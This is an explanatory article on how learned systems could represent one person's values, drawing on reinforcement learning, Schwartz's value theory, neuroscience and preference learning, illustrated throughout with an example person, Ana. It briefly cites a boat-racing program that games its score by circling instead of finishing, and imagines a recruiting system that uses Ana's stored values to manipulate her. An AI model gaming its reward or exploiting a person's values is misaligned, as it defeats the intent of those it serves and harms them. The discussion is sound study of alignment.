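# Representing an individual's values in learned systems for action guidance

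## What does it mean to represent a person's values?

Representing an individual's values is a problem in artificial intelligence that draws on psychology and moral philosophy. It arises when a learned system, a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules, acts for one identifiable person, for example by answering their mail or spending their money. Such a system needs a measure of how good each available action would be for that person. It also needs some representation of the ideas, such as care or honesty, by which the person judges actions. Separate research traditions have worked on these two needs, and both call their subject "value".

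Much of the related work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want or what they ought to do, concerns whose values a system should follow when people disagree. When a system represents only one person, that question mostly doesn't arise, and the difficulty lies in that person's own values. Suppose a company abroad has offered Ana a job while her father is ill. The assistant program that handles her correspondence can accept the offer, decline it, or ask the company to defer. What would the program have to contain to represent Ana's values?

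### Two senses of "value"

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, everything starts from a score. The score is the reward: a number attached to an outcome or a step, from which the system learns what to do. The rule by which the system picks an action in each situation is its policy. An action value is the total reward to expect from taking a given action in a given situation and following the policy from there on, which is how Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define it. In symbols:

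$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1+r_2+r_3+\dots \mid s,a,\pi\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy, and $r_1, r_2, r_3$ are the rewards that arrive one after another. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the ways things could turn out. (Many versions also shrink the later rewards, so that next year counts for less than tomorrow.)

Asking the company to defer brings Ana almost no immediate benefit. The action value of asking comes from what the extra weeks make possible. It also depends on the policy, since a deferral is worth little if the assistant then misses the new deadline.

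Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives a chess example of how such numbers arise. The program AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself for a few hours, and came to assign its queen a higher value than its knights. It would still give up the queen whenever that won the game. Philosophers call the queen's value instrumental and the value of winning final. Petersen reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that a reinforcement learner improves its estimates of instrumental value, while the final value stays fixed in the reward. In chess, the reward comes from the rules, which determine who has won. Nobody has written such a rule for Ana's life, so a system that works for her has to get its reward from evidence about her.

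Scientists who study human decisions use the word "value" in nearly the same way. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes value as a single number for how good or bad an option is to someone, which lets people trade off food, money, safety, leisure and company against each other.

Ana would probably not explain herself in those terms. If asked why she hesitates, she might say that she can't leave her father now. Her stated reason is care, which is a value concept, an abstract idea by which people judge actions and outcomes. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) lists features of values in this sense, including that they extend beyond any particular action or situation and that they serve as standards. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, call the two senses of value "economic value" and "core values".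 They observe that brain research had made much progress in finding where economic value is represented in the brain, but had paid less attention to why people value different things.

The reasons behind a person's choice matter for a system that has to act. Suppose a colleague of Ana's gets the same offer and also has an ill father, and declining has the highest action value for both of them. Ana would decline because of her father, while the colleague would decline because of a hatred of moving. If both fathers recover, Ana's answer should change and the colleague's should not, but a system could not predict this from the two action values alone. A complete reward function would handle the case, since it would score the situation with a healthy father separately, but someone would need evidence about Ana in that situation and every other one. A concept such as care lets a system apply what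 it learned in one situation to another that looks quite different.

Much of the recent work on values such as care and honesty uses language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. An embedding is a list of numbers that such a model computes for a text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples to shift its behaviour towards them.

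### The list of value concepts that researchers use most

A system that stores value concepts must start from a list of them, and most researchers use Schwartz's. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found 34 articles that used his theory and 10 that used moral foundations theory, which traces morality to several evolved motivations. Schwartz defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide a person's life. His 1992 theory had ten. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same range of values into nineteen and arranges them in a circle.

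| Group | Value concepts, in order round the circle |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought (having one's own ideas), self-direction in action (deciding for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by social standards), dominance (control over people), resources (control through wealth), face (protecting one's public image) |
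| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity (not upsetting people), humility |
| Self-transcendence | caring (devotion to the people close to one), dependability (being someone they can rely on), concern (justice and protection for everyone), nature, tolerance |

The circle closes, so tolerance sits next to self-direction in thought. Hedonism, face and humility lie on the borders between groups. A concept's place depends mainly on how compatible it is with each of the others when someone tries to serve both in one decision. Defying an authority serves both self-direction and stimulation, which are neighbours, but violates conformity, which lies across the circle. Ana's offer appeals to achievement and stimulation, while her father's illness bears on caring, which belongs to the group opposite self-enhancement. The circle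 is only a rough guide to her conflict, though. Schwartz and colleagues warn in a footnote that the distances around it may be unequal, so concepts drawn opposite each other are not always the ones most at odds.

The list of nineteen values separates societal security from personal security, which the older list had merged, and this distinction helps predict attitudes. In a study from Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who prized societal security tended to see immigration as harmful, while valuing personal security did not predict this view. The 2012 paper tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in ten countries. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested them on 53,472 people and could measure fifteen of the nineteen reliably in the vast majority of groups. *The Theory of Individual Values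 in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the circular arrangement of values broadly held for 9,590 Chinese participants, though some values were out of place. Answers to the three questions about humility agreed poorly with each other, with a reliability of 0.47, compared with around 0.7 for most of the other values.

People differ more in how they rank value concepts than in which ones they recognise. A person's value profile lists how much weight they give each concept. For a system working for Ana, getting her profile right matters more than getting the circle right.

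Schwartz's theory appeals to engineers partly for practical reasons. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) gives three reasons for choosing it: the definitions are clear enough for a language model to judge whether a text expresses a value, the circle of values encodes trade-offs, and a tested questionnaire already exists. Its method could use any other list of values with equally clear definitions.

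This list covers motives in general, so it includes power and pleasure. Honesty has no entry of its own, though an earlier questionnaire used "honest" as one of its items for benevolence. The concepts are also very abstract. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call the theory a good starting point for AI but doubt that it can link values to behaviour directly. Their example is a factory that pollutes a region and brings it jobs. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, both for the good of the community. Knowing that Ana ranks caring first therefore doesn't settle whether caring means staying at her father's bedside or earning enough abroad to pay for his nurse.

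### What Ana says, does, needs and values

Values are easily mistaken for other things a system might follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) examines six candidates, mostly for the case of one person and one system, and finds problems with each.

The first option is to represent a person's instructions, but a system can take these too literally. Ana writes "keep my options open", so the assistant never replies to the company and the offer lapses. Gabriel describes a boat-racing game in which a program trained to maximise its score circled to collect points and never finished the race. Following Ana's intentions would be better, but she may not have formed any yet, or they may rest on bad information.

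Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour shows them to prefer. Suppose Ana has taken every foreign posting she was offered. Many reward functions fit that record equally well, including one based on ambition and one based on dislike of her home town. Gabriel notes that nobody can choose among them without contestable assumptions about how rational people are. The record also covers only the choices she has faced, and she made none of them while her father was ill. Gabriel adds that preferences adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little may have learned to ask for less.

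One fix is to ask what Ana would want if she were informed and reasoned well. This removes plain mistakes, but it requires a standard for being informed and reasoning well that can't be learned by observing Ana, and she might still want harmful things. Her interests are different from both her actual and her informed wants. They include health, security, relationships and whatever else makes her life go well, whether or not she wants it. Gabriel finds more agreement about these than one might expect. But the fact that something is in her interest doesn't show that she ought to do it, since even theft can be in someone's interest.

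The last option on Gabriel's list is values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Gabriel takes values to be, roughly, facts about what is good or bad and worth promoting, but concedes that in practice a system can only follow somebody's beliefs about them. In Ana's case, those beliefs are her own. Gabriel favours this option partly because it can let the person direct the system within limits that protect everyone else.

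*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition is too vague to build on. It proposes a narrower one, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those they hold merely as a means to something else. This definition is easy to apply to Ana, who wants the higher salary to pay for the nurse. Asked why she wants a nurse for her father, she has little to add except that he is her father. Care is therefore one of her values, and the higher salary is only a means.

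Ana's choices are still useful evidence of her values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about values but are not the right target for alignment. Common practice does not clearly separate the two. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that existing systems rely heavily on what people click, though a click may neither benefit a person nor reflect what they value. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the usual way of training language models on human ratings has the same defect because it treats every rating alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

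### Three tests for a representation

The least demanding way to check whether Ana's assistant represents her values is to see whether anyone can read information about them out of the system. We can call this the readout test. For a language model, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal numbers. They could record those numbers while the assistant reads Ana's messages, and train a probe to pick out the messages in which care is at stake. A good score is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the probe and the examples as well as on the model, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains.

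The use test also requires the information to affect what the system does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. The first two are that a pattern of activity must carry information about a property and that the system must use this information for its task. The paper does not use the third, which concerns misrepresentation. Real networks can carry information they do not use. In experiments for *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered grammatical properties from models that could not have used those properties for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as possibly left over from earlier processing and never used downstream. The direct way to check for use is to change only the stored information and see whether the action changes.

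Questionnaires don't avoid this problem. Researchers now give language models value surveys, but *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) notes that little is known about whether a shift in a model's survey answers carries over to its behaviour outside the survey.

Harding's criteria apply to any property, including tense and sentiment. A claim about Ana's values must also pass a test of whether the information is specific to her, because an average profile can easily pass for a personal one. Resonate's *Cross-Cultural Evidence for the Theory of Basic Values*, a company help page and therefore a weak source, summarises research in which individuals differed substantially but whole societies ranked the values in much the same order. If that is right, a system that gave everyone the common ranking would seem to represent nearly everyone's values. A fair test compares how well Ana's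 stored profile predicts her with how well the average profile or a stranger's does.

Assistants can fail in different places. Suppose one runs on a language model that has read a year of Ana's messages, and a probe clearly shows that she ranks care above achievement. But the part of the program that picks the reply compares only salaries, and it accepts the job. Changing the weight on care doesn't change the answer, so this assistant passes the readout test but fails the use test.

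Now suppose the assistant has a weight on care that anyone can look up, and it asks for a deferral because of that weight. If the weight were zero, it would accept. The assistant therefore meets the conditions for readout and use. But its makers gave every customer the same weight, so it would also have asked for a deferral for the colleague who hates moving. It fails the person test, and Ana, who is happy with the reply, might never find out.

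A different design fine-tunes the model on Ana's past letters. The resulting model answers like Ana and unlike the colleague, but probing it reveals nothing that resembles care. The probe may have been poor, or the model may have learned only Ana's habit of asking for more time. If it learned only the habit, it will work for her until she wants a quick answer.

Representing someone's values means having a model of those values, whatever the model is used for. A system could therefore pass all of these tests and still work against Ana. For example, the company's own recruiting program might store how much she cares about her father and use that to time a generous offer to relocate him as well.

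The person test also assumes that Ana has settled values for the stored profile to match, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cautions that values and preferences are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit. If she puts care first on Monday but achievement first on Thursday, after a good call with the hospital, it isn't obvious which answer the assistant should store.

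## How do people themselves hold values?

The human brain is the only known system that has both abilities Ana's assistant needs. People learn from experience which actions benefit them, and they also judge actions by ideas such as care and honesty. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about the first ability, but it is much less clear how the ideas come to influence people's choices. Most detailed proposals about this come from AI researchers who drew on existing brain science and psychology but ran no experiments of their own.

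### Habits and plans

Suppose Ana has taken several foreign postings and enjoyed them all. One way for a brain to use this experience is to keep a running score for accepting a posting and adjust it after each one. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives a basic rule of this kind, known as Q-learning:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')-Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right]$$

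$Q$ is again the action value, $s$, $a$ and $r$ are as before, and $s'$ is the next situation. The term with "max" is the action value of the best available next move, which $\gamma$ shrinks because it lies in the future. The bracket is the gap between how things went and what the old action value predicted. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update corrects.

Say Ana's score for accepting is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Now that her father is ill, every posting would bring a reward of −10 and no reward afterwards. One posting lowers the score to 6, and the next three lower it to 2.8, 0.24 and −1.8. She would have to go abroad four times before habit inclined her to refuse.

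Ana can also plan, because she knows what her actions can lead to. She can imagine the flat abroad, the phone ringing and the nine hours of travel, and change her mind before she goes anywhere. Researchers call this model-based learning because it relies on a model of the world, and they call learning by habit model-free. Planning adapts faster than habit, but it takes effort and a decent model, so it makes sense for a brain to use both.

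Beren Millidge, whose background is in neuroscience and machine learning, gives a simplified account of where this happens in the brain. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, learn habits from reward, and dopamine signals when a reward was better or worse than expected. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plans and can override a habit. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, notes that the brain may have several reward-learning mechanisms, and that how they interact over values and morality still needs investigation.

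The two kinds of learning should lead to different moral choices. If a child is scolded for lying often enough, lying itself acquires a low score, and the adult will hesitate even over a lie that hurts nobody. A planner would consider the lie's consequences and tell it if they were good enough.

People show signs of both attaching scores to acts and planning by outcomes. Sotala describes a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt put to people, in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say it was wrong, then give reasons that the story has already ruled out, such as birth defects. A score attached to the act would produce this pattern, but so would an inborn aversion to incest. As for planning, theories that combine quick emotional reactions with slower reasoning correctly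 predicted that less emotional people would make more "utilitarian" judgements in moral dilemmas, that is, judgements based on the total outcome.

### One scale for snacks, money and other people's pain

A habit and a plan can lead Ana toward different replies, but she has to send one. The common-currency view, that people compare options by a single number, would explain how she can choose. Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) looked for such a number in the brain in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods in Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*. They scanned people who were making real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer items and gambles for money. Activity in one area, low in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, tracked how much the person valued the item, for all three kinds of goods. But a scanner averages over a great many neurons, so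 the same area could contain separate groups of cells for food and money.

None of those goods involved a moral concern. In *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) put 160 volunteers in anonymous pairs and had one person in each pair trade money against painful electric shocks. The decider kept the money, while the shocks went sometimes to the decider and sometimes to the stranger. Most deciders gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, on average about twice as much. They also took longer over choices that affected the stranger, which is consistent with some deliberation. So people can put a price on a moral concern, and the price differs from person to person.

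Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2017) then had people do a similar task in a brain scanner for *Moral Transgressions Corrupt Neural Representations of Value*. Part of the basal ganglia responded to the money on offer, but in the people most reluctant to hurt the stranger, it responded less to money that came from hurting them. Moral concern therefore seems to change how the brain responds to reward, rather than only blocking a harmful choice at the last moment.

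This is good evidence that moral considerations and ordinary rewards are combined somewhere in the brain. But it is correlational, like the probe results that the readout test relies on, and we can learn little from it about which concept was involved. A decider who spared the stranger might have been thinking about care, fairness, or what the experimenters would think.

### Which comes first, the concept or the reward?

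Sotala's account starts from the fact that no two situations are quite the same, so every reward learner must treat some of them as alike. Suppose that acting in situation $s_1$ brings a reward, and that a single step leads to $s_1$ from each of $s_2$ to $s_5$. Sotala expects a successful creature to form one concept covering those four situations and to store it close to its concept of $s_1$.

He finds something similar in a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games from reward. Researchers examined how it represented Space Invaders and found that screens with similar value lay close together in its internal space, even if they looked different. Screens that looked similar but differed in value lay further apart.

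On this account, human values are concepts that people abstract from situations in which they have received rewards. A person then comes to value those situations for their own sake. For example, Ana felt close to someone each time she sat up with a sick friend, cooked for a neighbour or drove her father to the hospital. "Care" is her concept for what these occasions have in common, and she values it even when nobody thanks her.

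Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of this value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries. Some of the evidence comes from rats, which usually dislike an intensely salty taste but start to want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tasted it in that state. Fear spreads in a similar way. Someone afraid of snakes may begin to avoid the zoo, and later any occasion on which a friend might suggest going there. A reinforcement learner also passes value backwards, from an outcome to whatever tends to come before it.

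The theory covers only part of what motivates people. Brain research distinguishes liking something from wanting it. An addict, for example, can crave a drug without enjoying it. Sotala focuses on liking because it seems closer to what people truly value, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also admits that he would not have predicted the result about less emotional people from his account, and that the account is not yet specific enough to yield new predictions.

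Millidge, by contrast, thinks that people's values are primarily linguistic concepts, and that most of them form before any reward is attached to them. A child hears a lot of praise, blame and gossip, and its brain learns to predict this talk much as a language model learns to predict text. The concept of honesty forms because it helps with the prediction. At this stage the child understands honesty but doesn't yet care about it.

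People come to care about a value such as honesty through a reward model, a part of the brain that estimates how rewarding something will be. Adults reward honest behaviour and use the word "honest" alongside words like "good", so the reward model learns to score honesty highly. The concept can then guide action through habits of thought that a person builds around it, or the person can ask what an honest person would do and imagine actions that fit. Millidge expects this second route to matter most when people have enough food and safety, because strong bodily rewards are then rare and something else has to determine what they do.

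Unlike Sotala's account, Millidge's explains why political opinions that have no logical connection so often occur together. Millidge proposes that when people keep hearing two ideas mentioned together, the ideas move closer in the brain's map of concepts, and a good or bad feeling about one spreads to the other. If everyone around Ana mentions ambition and selfishness together, she may come to feel uneasy about the job for a reason that has nothing to do with her father.

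The disagreement matters for anyone building a model of Ana. If Sotala is right, her idea of care depends on what has been rewarding in her own life, and a system would need her history to recover it. If Millidge is right, most of the concept is available in the language of the people around her, and a system trained on enough text would already have something close to it, but would lack information about how strongly she feels about it. An experiment could test whether Ana groups situations by how they turned out for her or by how people talk about them, but neither author reports one. The scanner studies don't decide between the two accounts, because moral concepts feed into reward in both. Millidge thinks his general picture of the brain's systems is broadly right, but he describes the theory of values built on it as highly speculative and expects to be wrong about many parts of it.

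### Feelings about thoughts

Byrnes, in *Valence & Normativity*, attaches value to thoughts. In his model, one part of the brain produces a thought and another part gives it a valence, a single number for how good or bad it is. If the thought "I'll get up now" has positive valence, it stays and the person probably gets up. If the valence is negative, some other thought replaces it. Concepts such as "the moon" or "capitalism" have a valence as well, but only as pieces of larger thoughts. As a rough approximation, the valence of the whole is a weighted average:

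$$V(\text{thought})\approx\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is the valence of one piece, and $w_i$ is its weight, which depends largely on attention. Suppose the career the job offers Ana has a valence of +6 and leaving her father has a valence of −8. While she reads the contract, the career gets 70% of her attention and leaving her father gets 30%, so the thought of accepting comes out at +1.8. While she packs her father's hospital bag, the weights swap, and the same thought comes out at −3.8.

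A shift in attention could explain why Ana answered differently on Monday and Thursday, even if her feelings about care and achievement hadn't changed. A system that stored one of the two answers would be storing what she was attending to that day along with her values.

The weighted average has obvious exceptions. For example, people enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat, even though they hate the enemy, who is part of that thought. In a passage rewritten in June 2026, Byrnes says the average describes only the brain's learned guess about valence, which innate drives such as hunger, pain and the wish to be liked can override. He adds that he has not worked out all the details.

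Byrnes holds that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives. Millidge grants that reward attaches people to their values, but he thinks innate drives explain little about the values people would want an AI to have, because those come from culture. The shock experiment doesn't show which view is right. The deciders may have spared the stranger out of inborn compassion, or because they had grown up hearing that it's wrong to hurt people for money.

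Byrnes gives a separate explanation for what people say about their values. When Ana says "family comes first", her brain is mostly rating the thought of saying those words. How she would look to herself and to the listener strongly affects that rating, while the actual evenings at the bedside are distant and vague. She can therefore be entirely sincere and still take the job. Similarly, the smoker who announces that he is quitting feels an urge to smoke and dislikes having it, but the dislike influences what he says more than what he does.

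Byrnes is willing to define a person's values as whatever they would list if asked. Such values may have very little effect on behaviour, but he doesn't think they are meaningless. He expects someone who values being a good friend but is a bad one to feel guilty, deny it, make excuses or avoid the subject. If none of that happens, he concludes that the person was lying or confused about the value. This suggests that a system with access to Ana's messages should look at what she apologises for as well as what she does.

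### Influences that depend on the situation

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner tie values even more closely to circumstances. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, illustrates their theory with an example about friendship. Someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, which is rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell the joke. After enough such occasions, just seeing the friend pushes the person towards spending time together. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. A person's values are the collection of their shards, each of which acts mainly in situations like those that formed it.

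Their theory makes a more worrying prediction for Ana than the others do. Her care for her father would be strong at his bedside and weak in an office abroad where nothing reminded her of him. She would still care about him, but that care would seldom influence her. An assistant that learned about her from her work email alone might conclude that she hardly cares about him.

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which animals and people learn to link a cue with a reward. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which can make values less local than it predicts. For example, people apply principles in situations where they have never been rewarded for doing so. The slower choices on behalf of the stranger also suggest that those choices involved more than an automatic response.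 Millidge, who took many of his ideas from shard theory, similarly complains that the important shards are habits of thought and that the theory puts too much stress on habits of behaviour.

General principles are hard to explain with any theory that builds values out of local habits. A contributor to the forum discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* tries to do so with the example of someone who learned early not to steal and later meets utilitarianism, which would allow robbing a bank if the money made enough people happy. Because of the older value, the person might reject utilitarianism, apply it only to matters such as choosing a charity, or adopt a version that includes a rule against theft. This fairly describes how people argue with themselves, but the contributor's further claim that brain circuits act to preserve themselves is much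 more doubtful. Another participant points out that ordinary learning explains some of the same facts more simply.

### Being wrong about one's own values

People often say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer". Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks literally in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. In their account, people have beliefs about their own values, these beliefs can be mistaken, and reward is evidence for or against them.

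Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then they learn that they have eaten ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their opinion of the dish. When they hear that it is healthy, they raise their opinion again, without any feeling involved, because they already believed that health was valuable. Finally, they reflect that the thought of insects in the mouth disgusts them automatically, so their disgust was poor evidence about what they value. They discount the disgust, though they may still feel it.

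Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose Ana feels dread when she opens the offer. Beforehand she thought it 50% likely that the move would go against something she values, and 20% likely, independently, that she has a fear of flying. Either would produce the dread, and nothing else would. The dread raises the first probability to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Then she remembers feeling the same before a holiday flight and realises that she is afraid of flying. That fear is enough to explain the dread, so the probability that the move goes against something she values falls back to 50%.

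In the simplest reward learner, the dread would lower the score for accepting, whatever had caused it. If people reason as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, a system could not infer Ana's values directly from her reactions, because it would have to account for what else might have caused them. The evidence for the proposal is mostly how people talk, and Byrnes could reply that talking this way is another thing people do because it feels right.

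Wentworth and Lorell also define values differently from Byrnes, as a structure in the mind that is distinct from what a person says, does or enjoys. They don't explain how anyone would locate this structure. Byrnes would call Ana's answer her values, while Wentworth and Lorell would call it her best guess about her values, which might be wrong.

### The options a person sees

All these accounts locate values in what a person feels, predicts or believes about the options. Aronowitz objects to a simple version of this idea, which identifies values with the quantities in a reward system. Aronowitz argues that how a person divides up the possibilities in the first place is part of what they value.

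The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and kept the religious law. She is now an atheist, and her feelings, words and choices are all secular. Yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still plans her week around the Sabbath. Asking "meat or dairy?" leads to a different lunch than asking "spicy or not?" would, so her old values still affect what she does, although she no longer attaches any reward to them.

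Perhaps the divisions merely reflect her values. Aronowitz considers this possibility by imagining a robot in a hedge maze. A designer who has fixed the robot's reward can score each way of representing the maze by the usefulness of the best plan it allows, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. The divisions then follow from the reward, since a robot that finds the exit needs a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs their height.

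In people, language and memory also shape the divisions. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018), whose experiment Aronowitz describes, showed videos to native speakers of French and German and asked them to press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, a change that French tends to mark with a new verb. Old divisions also persist in memory, and rebuilding them whenever a person's values change takes effort. Aronowitz concludes that the divisions hold information about values that the person's current rewards don't contain.

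The experiment shows that language affects how people divide up what they see. It doesn't show that abandoned values survive in those divisions, and Aronowitz found no study that had looked for this. The argument must also show that the divisions are part of valuing, not only that they influence choice. Aronowitz describes a man, Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single with double panes and never considers the coating, though he knows it matters far more to birds. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent, because someone who cares about a thing also pays attention to the distinctions that matter to it. Hamza might instead care about birds and plan badly. That seems the fairer description if he overlooked the coating once, but if he overlooked birds in every plan he made, it would be hard to go on saying that he cared.

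An assistant also has to divide up the possibilities. Ana's assistant was built to accept the offer, decline it or ask for more time. If she had read the company's letter herself, she might have asked whether she could do the job from home until her father recovered. Even if the assistant gave care exactly the right weight, it would never send that reply, because it compares only the three options it was built with.

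## How is the worth of an action to one person learned?

Ana's assistant needs a number for the worth of each reply it compares, which it can only estimate from evidence such as what she did on other occasions and which of two drafts she picked. Researchers have two standard ways of turning such evidence into a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a person's actions. Preference learning infers one from pairwise comparisons, which are records that a person preferred one of two options. Once a system has a reward, it can compute action values by planning or by ordinary reinforcement learning.

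### Working backwards from actions

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for the first route. A program observes someone and treats their policy as the best one for some unknown reward. It then searches for a reward whose best policy would produce the same or nearly the same behaviour.

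Suppose Ana usually takes a forty-minute tram ride after work to sit with her father. A reward for comfort alone can't explain this, because she would be more comfortable going straight home. The visit must have a separate reward that outweighs the tram ride. If the ride scores −2 and going home scores 0, any reward above 2 for the visit makes going the better plan. If she had gone every evening, a reward of 3 for the visit would explain her choices as well as a reward of 300.

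Many methods estimate how strong a preference is by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. In the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is its action value and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option. If $\beta$ is 1 and Ana goes on nine evenings out of ten, the visit and the tram ride together must be worth about 2.2. Since the tram ride is worth about −2, the visit is worth about 4.2, an estimate that depends on the evenings she stayed away.

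A program can assign a probability to each possible reward instead of settling on one. Ramachandran and Amir computed these probabilities by combining the evidence with prior knowledge. Such a program can give a reward of 300 a low but nonzero probability. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* defines every reward learner as a rule that turns a history of observations into probabilities over candidate rewards.

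### Fitting a reward to choices

Comparisons ask less of Ana. The assistant shows her two drafts, $x$ asking the company to defer and $y$ accepting the offer, and she picks one. The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out as follows:

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

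Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2.2 gives 90%.

Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, a program minimises a loss, which adds up $\ln(1+e^{-(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))})$ over all the choices. Suppose Ana sees this pair ten times, in slightly different wording, and picks the deferral nine times. If $d$ is the reward difference, the loss is

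$$9\ln(1+e^{-d})+\ln(1+e^{d})$$

The loss falls from 6.93 at $d=0$ to its minimum of 3.25 at $d=\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, then rises to 4.18 at $d=4$. At the minimum, the predicted probability equals the observed 90%. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change the loss, because the formula uses only their difference. The method therefore needs no absolute scores, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

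For a language model, $r$ is usually a network that reads the situation and a reply and produces a number, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared. If all the choices come from one person, the result is an individual reward model, a learned function that predicts how that person would score an option. (One person rarely makes enough choices to train a large network, so some systems learn only personal weights on features that many people share.)

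Ana's difference of 2.2 reflects both how strong her preference is and how consistently she chooses. Some methods compared in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) multiply the difference by a reliability number for each person. With one person and one pair, a reliability of 2 and a difference of 1.1 fit as well as a reliability of 1 and a difference of 2.2.

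Response times could help to separate the two. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which evidence builds up at a rate $v$ until it reaches a threshold $b$. The rate depends on how much better one option is. The choice probability is $\sigma(2bv)$, so choices alone reveal only the product $bv$. Someone with $b=1$ and $v=1.1$ chooses exactly like someone with $b=2$ and $v=0.55$, but in this model the second person takes four times as long on average. Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate a population's average preference, assuming that everyone shares one threshold. They also point out that the standard datasets for language models don't record response times. Even if they did, Ana might answer slowly only because she was interrupted.

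Some patterns of choice don't fit any single reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes preferences that form a cycle because different attributes decide different comparisons. Ana might prefer deferring to accepting, accepting to declining, and declining to deferring because a deferral drags the decision out. If she follows each preference nine times in ten, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts that she is equally likely to choose either reply in any pair.

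### What pooling does to the individual

The usual reward model for a language model combines choices from many people. Say Ana's friend Marko sees the same two drafts and has no reason to stay at home.

| Whose choices | Deferral picked | Acceptance picked | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 1 | +2.2 |
| Marko | 1 | 9 | −2.2 |
| Both, pooled | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The pooled model gives each of the two people a 50% chance of picking the deferral. A model fitted to either person alone would predict that person's choice correctly nine times in ten. More data of the same kind wouldn't help the pooled model, because the two people's choices would still cancel out, even with a thousand from each.

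This happens because the pooled loss doesn't record who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026) describes the result as a fit to an average rater who matches no individual annotator (a person who supplies judgements). Inverse reinforcement learning can also pool people. Arora and Doshi's (2021) survey of that field gives the example of cars merging onto a freeway, where a program learns the safety and speed preferences of "a typical driver".

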